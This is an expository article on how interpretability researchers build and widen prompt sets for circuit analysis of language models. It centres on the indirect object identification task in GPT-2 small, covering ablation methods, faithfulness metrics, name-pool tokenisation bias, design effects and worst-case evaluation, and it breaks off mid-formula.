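# Widening interpretability test sets with larger word lists, paraphrased templates and real text

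## Templated prompts, circuits and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could write the method down. With language models, researchers usually pick one narrow task, find the parts of the model that seem to perform it, and switch off everything else to see whether the model can still do the task. The result depends heavily on the prompts. Most of these prompts come from templates, which are fixed sentences with empty slots that a program fills from short word lists. Templates make the experiments practical, but they also mean a published account of how a model does something can rest on a dozen or so sentence patterns. Researchers have since tried to widen these prompt sets.

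### Indirect object identification

The most studied task of this kind is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the task to study GPT-2 small, a language model with roughly 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Much of the model's appeal is that it is tiny by present standards, so a researcher can inspect every part.

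The original prompts came from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". A program fills the slots with two different names, a place and an object. These words are called fillers, and the list for each slot is a filler pool. The original pools held 100 English first names and 20 hand-picked common words for places and objects.

Each template also comes in two orders. In the template just quoted, the giver, B, comes first in the opening clause, so the names run B, A, B, A, which researchers call BABA order. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA order, as in the prompt about Mary and John. A test set needs both orders because if every prompt were BABA, a model could score perfectly by always repeating the second name, without detecting that any name occurs twice.

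A hundred names make 9,900 ordered pairs, and 15 templates, each in two orders, turn those into 297,000 prompts without varying the places or objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time and gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

### Why researchers use templates

One reason is that nobody has to label the answers. A program fills slot A with a name, so the correct answer is already known, and so is the most likely wrong one. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a raw score called a logit, so a simple measure of performance is the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the wrong name's. A difference of zero means the model gives both names the same probability. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the IOI set, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct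 name.

Templates also keep prompts aligned token by token. Wang and colleagues used only single-token fillers, so within one template the second mention of the giver always falls at the same position, whichever names are used. A researcher can then describe what the model computes at that position and average it over many prompts.

Templates also make it easy to give each clean prompt a corrupted partner, a copy in which the information that determines the answer has been changed. For IOI, the usual partner fills the same template with three unrelated names: "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". These ABC prompts are still grammatical, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one answer. A smaller change also works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaced only the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John"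 about equally likely.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of partner partly defines the task. If the partner swaps in a random name, for instance, the experiment tests whether the model scores the right name above a random one, which is a narrower task than producing the right name. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, object to using matched pairs at all, arguing that they take a lot of work to build and tie the resulting circuit to the way someone designed the prompts.

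### The circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer that keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Every component reads from that vector and adds its own output to it. The main components are 144 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. Because all outputs are added to the same stream, any component's output can reach any later component. Each such connection is an edge, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges that someone claims is responsible for a task.

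The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI has 26 attention heads, and according to them it carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Drop the name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

On the prompt about Mary and John, the circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to (that is, draw information from) the first "John" and record that the name has appeared before and where. Four induction heads get the same information indirectly. Two previous token heads first store information about "John" at the word after its first mention, and the induction heads then match the second "John" to that stored information. At the last word of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", the repeated name) pass the information about the repetition to three name mover heads, which copy whichever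 name they attend to into the output. This makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary".

The remaining ten heads are two negative name movers and eight backup name movers. The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate is a hedge against serious mistakes. The backup name movers are included mainly because of what they do when the ordinary name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to collapse when they switched off all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

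One detail of the signal matters for anyone who wants to reword the prompts. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding in these heads' outputs from doctored prompts, and found that the logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for name information that is intact, random or reversed. So about 70% of the effect comes from where "John" stood. The position seems to be a relative one, since using outputs from prompts with longer openings, with the two mentions of the name the same distance apart, left the logit difference at 3.57.

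### Ablation, and how the authors tested the circuit

To ablate a component is to replace its activation (its output on the current prompt) with another value to remove the information it carries. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and later components may depend on the usual value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. They used ABC prompts as the reference set and took a separate average for each template and position. Averaging keeps what the reference prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name belongs in a given position, and removes what varies, such as which name it is.

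Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a single corrupted prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it because the model produces the replacement value itself, whereas an average may be unlike any real activation. The drawback is that the names in that prompt can influence the output.

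To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, run the clean prompts and compare the result with the full model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two agree. Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit but left the MLPs intact. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks. A cut-down circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the real proposal. The authors therefore added two more tests. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked that both lost about the same amount. Random selections of heads passed, and so did whole head types, but a search for the worst selection turned up gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. For minimality, they checked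 that every head earned its place, and each one did shift the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's in some setting. All three tests drew on the same templates and word lists that had produced the circuit. (The authors did also write prompts that break the three-step algorithm, by repeating both names.)

### Scoring edges automatically

Wang and colleagues found their attention heads by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which works through the model from output to input, ablates one edge at a time and permanently deletes the edge if the output barely changes. Testing each edge requires at least one run of the model, and there are tens of thousands of edges.

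Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge by taking the difference between its corrupted and its clean activation and multiplying it by the gradient, the rate at which the performance measure changes as that activation changes. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

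$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

with $z_u$ and $z'_u$ the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $L$ a loss such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, and the edges with the largest scores make up the circuit.

The estimate is a linear extrapolation and can be badly off. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27) between EAP scores and the real effects of ablation, although the resulting circuits matched earlier ones found by hand well. A typical failure occurs when an edge's gradient is near zero at the clean prompt, even though replacing the whole activation would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues' EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean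 inputs. Five points were enough in their experiments.

Both methods score each edge on each prompt and then average the scores over prompts, so the choice of prompts affects the circuit itself.

### Faithfulness in numbers

The literature has two formulas for faithfulness, and they give different numbers. Write $m$ for the average logit difference, $C$ for the circuit, $G$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. The older formula divides the circuit's score by the model's:

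$$\frac{m(C)}{m(G)}$$

The normalised formula first subtracts what the empty circuit achieves:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If a full model scores 3.5, a circuit 3.0 and an empty baseline 0.5, the first formula gives 3.0/3.5 = 0.86 and the second gives 2.5/3.0 = 0.83. The difference hardly matters for a good circuit, but it does for a useless one. A circuit that scores 0.5, the same as the baseline, gets 0.14 from the first formula and 0 from the second. Mueller and colleagues chose the second, normalised formula for this reason, since 0 then means that the circuit does no better than the baseline and 1 means that it matches the full model. But normalising also makes the result depend on the corrupted prompts. If those prompts reverse the answer, the baseline might be −3.5, and a circuit that still scored 3.0 would get 0.93.

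Under both formulas, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can outperform the full model and score above 1. A circuit that prefers the wrong name can score below 0.

The choice of ablation affects a circuit's faithfulness score more than the choice of formula does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested the IOI circuit with a range of reasonable procedures. Ablating individual edges at the positions the circuit specifies, which is arguably the fairest reading of what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Dividing the average scores, as Wang and colleagues did, also gives a lower percentage than dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the same 26 heads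 with the normalised formula and got 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. Any comparison between two sets of prompts has to keep all these choices fixed, or a change in method will look like a change in the circuit.

Logit difference has a blind spot as well: it looks at two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A circuit that ranks "them" above both names can still get full marks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing the entire output. If $P(w)$ is the probability the full model gives to token $w$ and $Q(w)$ is the probability the circuit gives it, the divergence is

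$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Conmy and colleagues came to prefer it after seeing the logit difference vary between 1.5 and 5.0 within one run of an early version of their algorithm. They called it the least flawed measure they had tried, which seems about right. It has no upper bound, so a KL divergence of 2 is harder to interpret than a faithfulness of 0.8.

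### Edge overlap

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. Researchers compare two circuits with each other by their edge overlap, or Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 distinct edges, so their overlap is 60/140 = 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of edges that each circuit shares with the other, but it is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share less than one edge on average.

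*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applies the index to circuits from resampled data to measure how stable a discovery method is. The index is a poor substitute for a measure of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits could both share many components with a reference circuit but differ in how faithfully they reproduced the model's behaviour.

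### How little a large set can vary

Careful studies use one set of prompts to find a circuit (the discovery set) and a separate set to test it (the evaluation set). For example, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for evaluation on each version of a task. The split guards against a circuit that fits chance features of one sample. It guards against little else if both sets come from the same templates and word pools, because the held-out prompts then only recombine the same parts. Mueller and colleagues try to address this with a private test set whose names and objects appear nowhere in the public data.

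The original IOI set is large but repetitive. Its 297,000 combinations of names, orders and templates all join the two names with "and" and end in "to". Six of the 15 templates open with "Then,". Thirteen describe somebody giving something, and the other two describe somebody speaking after an argument. Later work has often used less. For their main IOI experiments, Conmy and colleagues took 50 examples from a single template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note that the widely used IOI data from the same project has only eight objects (ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack), and the circuit already does badly on some of them. The 2026 re-measurement by Zhang and colleagues again drew on 15 template families in ABBA and BABA order.

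A researcher could widen a test set in three ways. Larger word lists change only the names, places and objects, so the token positions still line up as long as each new word is one token long. Paraphrased templates change the wording around the slots but keep the task and the correct answer, and this usually shifts the token positions. Prompts from real text have no template to supply the correct answer and a matched corrupted prompt.

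New prompts added to the evaluation set test whether the existing circuit still matches the model on inputs that weren't used to find it. If they are added to the discovery set instead, they change the averages behind the edge scores and may therefore produce a different circuit. A high score for that circuit doesn't show whether the old one was right.

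## Building large pools of names, objects and other fillers

The simplest way to widen a set of prompts is to keep the templates and lengthen the word lists. This takes more than downloading a few thousand first names and having a program draw from them, because most of those names are unusable for circuit work, and the usable ones are not a representative sample of the list.

### From a source list to a filler pool

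Building a pool starts with a source list, and names can come from official records. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) uses US Social Security Administration data, and *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) uses 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register. Such records show how common a name is and who tends to have it. Objects and places have no such register. For the IOI task in their MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues reused part of the original lists, had ChatGPT suggest more names, places and everyday objects, and checked the suggestions by hand.

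The next step is to filter the names by tokenisation. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary and splits any name outside it into several tokens. "Emily" may be one token while "Emilee" is two, "Emi" and "lee". A two-token name shifts every later word by one position, which spoils the alignment that makes templates useful. It also leaves no single logit to read as the model's answer. Vocabularies also differ between models. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) give the example of "Nancy", which is one token for BERT, an older Google model, but two for GPT-2, "N" and "ancy".

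Mueller and colleagues kept only names that are a single token in all four of their models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They tested each name inside the phrase "I am {name}", a sensible precaution because many tokenisers treat a word after a space differently from the same word at the start of a text. They filtered only the names, and one of the places is "car dealership", so the position of the giver's second mention can vary even within a template, although a clean prompt and its corrupted partner still align.

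The model also has to be able to do the task with the new words, which can be measured in two ways. Ranked-choice accuracy counts a prompt as correct if the right name scores above the wrong one, while greedy accuracy requires the right name to score above every other token in the vocabulary. All four models get 100% ranked-choice accuracy on the public IOI test. Greedy accuracy is 92% for GPT-2 small and 71% for Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), presumably because Llama more often puts some other reasonable word first. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if its accuracy is at least 75% (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Llama-3.1 passes on IOI only by ranked-choice accuracy, which is closer to the logit difference.

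Averages like these can hide failures on particular names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a 2024 blog post, covers every filling of the original BABA templates and finds that the failures, 1.3% of the total, are concentrated in pairs such as Lisa giving something to Katie. Computing accuracy for each name is therefore worthwhile, and so is reporting which names were dropped, since removing every name a model gets wrong makes the model look more reliable than it is.

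Each prompt then needs a corrupted partner. Mueller and colleagues made eight for each prompt and kept the pairings fixed, so that everyone using the benchmark runs the same comparison. For circuits, they use the partner that replaces the second mention of the giver with a third name, so "Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Bob offered a nail to". They call this an ABC prompt, although Wang and colleagues used that label for prompts with three new names.

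The choice of the third name can matter in a large pool, though it hardly matters in a short list of common names. If "Bob" replaces a rare name, the two prompts differ in how common the name is as well as in whether it repeats, and the ablation removes both kinds of information. The fix is to draw a third name that is about as common as the one it replaces and has the same usual gender and number of tokens.

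A larger pool of names doesn't help if the comparison prompts are badly chosen. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a companion post to the original IOI paper, describes an early version of the analysis that ablated heads using averages over ordinary IOI prompts. Ablating the induction heads and duplicate token heads seemed to have very little effect. The averages still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one. Averaging over ten thousand names would have given the same result, because those templates repeat a name however they are filled.

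The last step is to hold some fillers out for testing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, split their names, objects and places evenly between training and test, and tested on a template not used in training. Mueller and colleagues divided their templates and word lists into four non-overlapping groups, for training, validation, a public test and a private test that only they can run. They generated 10,000 prompts per group, but each of the two test sets has only 1,000.

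### What the MIB test set changes

The private test set uses different names, objects, places and templates from the public data. This makes it a broad test, but if a circuit's score fell, it would be unclear whether the new fillers or the new templates caused the drop. Scoring the circuit on all four combinations of old and new fillers with old and new templates would separate the two effects with little extra work.

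The scores barely changed between the public and private IOI sets. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and measure how far the resulting curve lies from 1, so 0 is the best possible score. No method's score changed by more than 0.06 on any model. For EAP-IG as Hanna and colleagues proposed it, the two scores agreed to two decimal places on all four models.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The public test set already shares no names with the training data, so the comparison is between two sets of unfamiliar fillers and doesn't test whether circuits do better on familiar ones. Both sets also consist of common English names.

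The list sizes compare as follows:

| Prompt set | Templates | Names | Objects and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 | 100 | 20 common words |
| Makelov and colleagues | 3 | 216 | 144 objects, 75 places |
| Mueller and colleagues | 43 | 166 | 319 objects, 247 places |

The benchmark's totals are larger than the original set's in every column, but they are divided among four groups. If the groups are about equal, each has about 41 names and 11 templates, fewer of each than the original set had. Forty-one names make 1,640 ordered pairs, compared with 9,900 from the original hundred. Within any one group, then, the added variety is in the objects and places. Names and templates are fewer because the groups are kept separate, so a researcher who wants both separation and variety needs to start with much longer lists.

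### Which names survive the single-token filter

Tokenisers split most names in a long list into several tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei ran their half a million names through 12 language-model tokenisers. Only 23,095 names, under 5%, are a single token in at least one of them, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names ranges from 4,998 in DeepSeek's vocabulary to 20,020 in Aya's. A pool of single-token names that has to work across many models will therefore be small, however long the source list is.

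The filtered pool will also be skewed by gender and race. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of men's names are a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 25.7% of women's names. The rate is 47.2% for names that mostly White people have, 46.4% for Asian and Pacific Islander names, and 17.6% for Black names. Combining gender and race widens the gap, from 64.8% for White men's names to 12.1% for Black women's names. If a source list had equal numbers of men's and women's names, about two-thirds of the names left after filtering would be men's.

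Some of this is due to frequency and length, because tokenisers tend to give whole tokens to short, common strings. Nayeem and Rafiei separated the factors with a logistic regression, which estimates how each one multiplies the odds that a name is a single token:

| Difference between names | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more frequent (log scale) | 2.94 |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.51 |
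| Men's name rather than women's | 3.36 |
| Black rather than White | 0.42 |
| Hispanic rather than White | 0.47 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than White | 1.55 |

Each figure holds the other factors constant. Matching names on frequency alone would thus leave the pool unbalanced.

The standard remedy is stratified sampling, which sorts the source list into cells by frequency band, gender and ethnic association and takes the same number of names from each. At the rates above, getting ten usable names takes about 15 candidates from the White men's cell and about 83 from the Black women's cell, and more if each name must be a single token in several vocabularies. Some cells will run out, and it is more honest to report the gap than to fill it with names from neighboring cells.

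The alternative is to include multi-token names and analyse each token length separately, so that positions still line up within each group. This changes the task slightly, because two names that begin with the same token have the same first logit, and the usual logit difference can't distinguish them.

### Separating frequency, gender and ethnicity

An and Rudinger tested how far all this affects a model's behavior, using multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations where swapping one name for another shouldn't change the answer. Names from different groups differ in several ways at once, so they used a crossed design, with up to 30 names for each combination of ethnicity, gender and token count, 686 names in all. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a given word, such as "violent". Then they checked whether these records were enough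 to tell two groups of names apart, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

With BERT, accuracy was close to 100% for almost every pair of groups, including pairs that differed only in ethnicity or only in token count. The exceptions included single-token Asian names, where the records did not separate men's names from women's. Results for GPT-2 were weaker. Still, the demographic group a name is associated with and the way the tokeniser splits it each seem to make a difference independently.

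Nayeem and Rafiei instead paired 200 single-token names with 200 names of two or three tokens. The names in each pair came from the same gender and ethnic group and were similar in frequency, length and spelling. Using a prompt about a fellowship applicant, they measured the probabilities the model gave, midway through its layers, to adjectives such as "excellent" and "promising". They did the same for hiring, lending and medical assessment. The probabilities differed systematically between the two kinds of name in all eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. Nobody knows how often each name occurred in the training data, so the tokeniser may not be the cause.

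A crossed design estimates several factors in one experiment and shows whether they interact, but it needs enough names in every cell. Matched pairs control for more variables with fewer names, but address only one question at a time. For an IOI study of whether a circuit still works on rare names, matched pairs are probably the better choice.

None of these experiments used IOI, which may be less sensitive because the last part of its circuit mostly copies names. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of 1,000 samples, that name was among the five tokens the head boosted most. But the names were all common single tokens, and the result doesn't cover the earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

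Models also prefer some names to others, even when the pool is balanced. Bhetwal and colleagues collected 300,000 responses from six models asked to fill a blank with one of two names. The models tended to choose names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and White. Gender had the largest effect, and the preferences depended heavily on the sentence.

In an IOI prompt, a preference like this shifts the logit difference. Suppose the model's IOI mechanism contributes $s$ in favour of whichever name is correct, and the model has a standing preference $b$ for "Mary" over "John". The logit difference is then $s + b$ when "Mary" is correct and $s - b$ when "John" is. With $s = 3.5$ and $b = 1$, it is 4.5 on one prompt and 2.5 on the other, even though the mechanism contributes the same amount to both. Averaging over both role assignments for every pair of names recovers $s$,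 as long as $b$ stays the same when the roles change. Assigning roles at random also gives $s$ on average, but the preference remains in the data as noise.

### Objects that clash or suggest an answer

Objects are harder to fit into templates than names, which suit almost any sentence about people. In the benchmark's own illustration, Nick offers John a nail at a car dealership. A person can check every word on the lists of 319 objects and 247 places, but not all 78,793 pairs, and varying the verb multiplies that number again. Templates can also produce grammatical errors, such as "a apple" when "apple" fills the slot in "a [object]".

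Strange sentences are a confound because a circuit might do badly on them for reasons unrelated to the variety of words. The most reliable remedy is to label each object with its article and the verbs and places it goes with, and combine only words that fit. A remedy that takes less work is to score the finished prompts with another language model and discard the least probable ones. Using the model under study for this would be a mistake because it would select the prompts that suit that model.

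An object can also fit one answer too well. *Some Lessons Learned* gives two examples from the IOI work: after "decided to give a bone to", the words "a dog" become plausible, whereas "a kiss" makes a person's name more likely. The IOI researchers expect extra components to bring in the object's meaning and interfere with the circuit they described. They also report that the logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40%, for which they have no good explanation.

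Competition from "a dog" mainly lowers greedy accuracy and may not favour either name. A filler that favours one of the names is a worse problem. "Necklace", for instance, might favour a woman's name. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) discuss how much-discussed people such as politicians influence a model's representation of their first names. A prompt that puts a Donald in the White House could therefore favour "Donald" regardless of who is giving the object.

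Crossing helps here too, because an object's bias towards one kind of name cancels out if the object appears equally often with each kind as the answer. The corrupted prompt provides a more direct check. When Mary and John are at the store and *Bob* gives a kiss, neither Mary nor John is repeated, so any preference between them comes from the words themselves. Subtracting that preference from the clean prompt's logit difference gives a better estimate of the repetition's effect.

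### Why more fillers do not replace more templates

A large pool makes it easy to generate thousands of prompts, but error bars that treat those prompts as independent will be too small if prompts from the same template give similar results. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview 200 people in each of 15 towns, because neighbours resemble each other and the survey has sampled only 15 towns.

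Suppose there are $k$ templates with $m$ fillings each, and let $r$ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. This is also the correlation between two prompts from the same template. If the total variance is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the overall average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{r}{k} + \frac{1-r}{km}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr]$$

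For independent prompts it would be $\sigma^2/km$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. With 15 templates, 200 fillings each and $r = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.3 = 60.7$, so 3,000 prompts estimate the mean only as precisely as about 49 independent ones.

| Templates | Fillings per template | Prompts | Effective sample size at $r = 0.3$ |
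|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 45 |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | 49 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 50 |
| 43 | 70 | 3,010 | 139 |
| 150 | 20 | 3,000 | 448 |

The effective size can't exceed $k/r$, which is 50 for 15 templates, however many fillers there are. If the standard deviation of GPT-2 small's logit difference is 40% of its average of 3.56, or about 1.4, then 3,000 independent prompts would give a standard error of 0.03, while 49 would give 0.20.

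The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. At $r = 0.05$, the same 3,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the true value depends on the model and on what the researcher measures. The paper traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered by the wording of the template. In GPT-2 small, they split by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. So $r$ may well be higher for Pythia. Name order is less of a problem, because there are only two orders and a test set can include equal numbers of both.

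The formula also assumes that the templates are a random sample of the ways to word the task. But researchers write them by hand, often as variations on one another, so even 49 may be too high. The simplest safeguard is to average the scores within each template and compute the standard error from those averages.

Larger pools do reduce the clustering caused by repeating names across prompts. In 3,000 prompts built from 100 names, each name is the correct answer about 30 times, so a few names that the model handles badly can shift the result. With 1,000 names, each is the answer about three times.

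## What sampling many fillers has shown about circuits

A circuit can score well on average and still fail on particular words. To find these failures, researchers have run published circuits on very large numbers of filled templates and looked at the worst results. They have also repeated the search for a circuit with different groups of words, to see whether the choice of words changes which circuit they find.

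### A million pairs per task

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts each. One was the IOI circuit. Another was the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The docstring circuit belongs to a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs, and it predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function will describe next.

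For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and tried every combination. They ablated all edges outside the circuit by substituting activations from the corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. A sentence about a basketball at a house might therefore get its replacement activations from a sentence about a drink in a garden. Earlier studies had paired prompts more strictly, so the researchers also ran a matched version. In matched IOI pairs, the place and the object stay the same and only the names change.

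| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

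With unrestricted pairing, the worst IOI and docstring pairs lie more than five standard deviations above the mean. The greater-than circuit is more robust. Its worst pair is about three standard deviations above the mean, and the circuit's most likely completion still matched the model's in the ten worst pairs.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso offer a simple explanation for the greater-than failures. A clean year ending in 94 allows only five completions, while the corrupted year always ends in 01 and allows nearly all of them, so the two outputs are bound to differ. That can't be the whole story, because the corrupted years in the matched run also ended in 01, and there the divergence never exceeded 0.60. The noun seems to matter too: apart from the last two digits of the year, the worst pair differs only in having "voyage" instead of "dispute".

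Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", although the clean function had no such parameter. So something outside the circuit can carry at least some parameter names to the output.

### What matching the place and object changes

Matching the places and objects removes almost nine-tenths of the average IOI divergence, so most of the original figure came from their mismatch. It isn't obvious that a circuit should have to handle that mismatch.

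uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it should. Places and objects play no part in the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed, so changing them outside the circuit should be harmless. The trouble is that KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. The model presumably also uses the object to judge how likely "them" or "her" is, and a circuit for choosing between two names was never supposed to reproduce that.

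The lists of worst pairs fit this objection. With unrestricted pairing, the circuit's top word was "them" in eight of the ten cases and the correct name in the other two, and the repeated name was never among its top three. In the matched run, the repeated name was the circuit's top word in all ten cases. In one of these prompts, Brandon and Rachel are at the store and Rachel gives someone a basketball. The full model predicts "Brandon", and the circuit predicts "Rachel". Large failures are much rarer in the matched run, but they count more heavily against the proposed circuit because they are failures at IOI itself.

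The reported divergences of 13.50 and 13.35 in the unrestricted run are also puzzling, because they come from the two cases where the circuit ranked the correct name first. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked one must have a probability of at least 1/50,257 and can add no more than 10.8 to the divergence (using natural logarithms). The remaining tokens seem unlikely to make up the difference. This is a reason for some caution about the size of all the divergences in that run, including their mean of 5.15.

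### Romantic objects, or names?

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit do little in ordinary sentences but become active when a romantic object appears.

In the unrestricted run, six of the ten worst pairs have one of these objects, and the other four have a basketball. In all ten, the correct answer is a conventionally female name, such as Tiffany or Erica, and every name in the corrupted prompt is conventionally male. It is therefore unclear from this list whether the object or the swap from a woman's name to men's names causes the failure. The ten pairs also come from only six clean prompts, and four of the pairs share the prompt in which Justin gives a kiss and the answer is "Erica".

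A breakdown of the full million pairs by object and place is better evidence. In it, "kiss" and "necklace" do especially badly at the extreme percentiles, and since the program drew names at random, men's and women's names should be spread fairly evenly across objects. But there is no breakdown by the gender of the names, and the extremes may depend on very few prompts. With 1,000 clean prompts and eight objects, each object has about 125 prompts. Each prompt has 1,000 corrupted partners, so the top 0.1% of an object's pairs is only about 125 pairs, and a single odd prompt could account for all of them.

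The matched run helps more because gender can't explain its ten worst pairs. Seven have a man's name as the answer and three a woman's, and most of the corrupted prompts mix men's and women's names. The object pattern still appears, though ten examples chosen for being extreme aren't many. Eight of them involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight possible objects, so chance alone would give about four. Rachel is also the giver in four of the ten. All ten say that the two people "had a lot of fun at the" place, whereas all ten in the unrestricted list say that they "went to the" place, so the wording may have differed between the two runs along with the pairing.

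A crossed design would settle the question by pairing every object equally often with men's and women's names as the answer, as the giver and in the corrupted prompt. The experiment would be small because there are only eight objects.

### How many prompts a worst-case claim needs

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a circuit's divergence stays below some value on at least 95% of prompts. The 95th percentile of a sample is a risky figure to quote, because it falls below the true percentile about half the time. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a margin. To bound the $p$-th percentile $x_p$ (with $p$ written as a fraction), they sort $n$ independent results from smallest to largest and quote the one at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. Call that value $\hat{x}_p$. It is too low only if too many of the results happened to fall below the true percentile, and the number that do so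 follows a binomial distribution. Hence

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\bigl(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\bigr)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial probability. Nothing here depends on the shape of the distribution of divergences.

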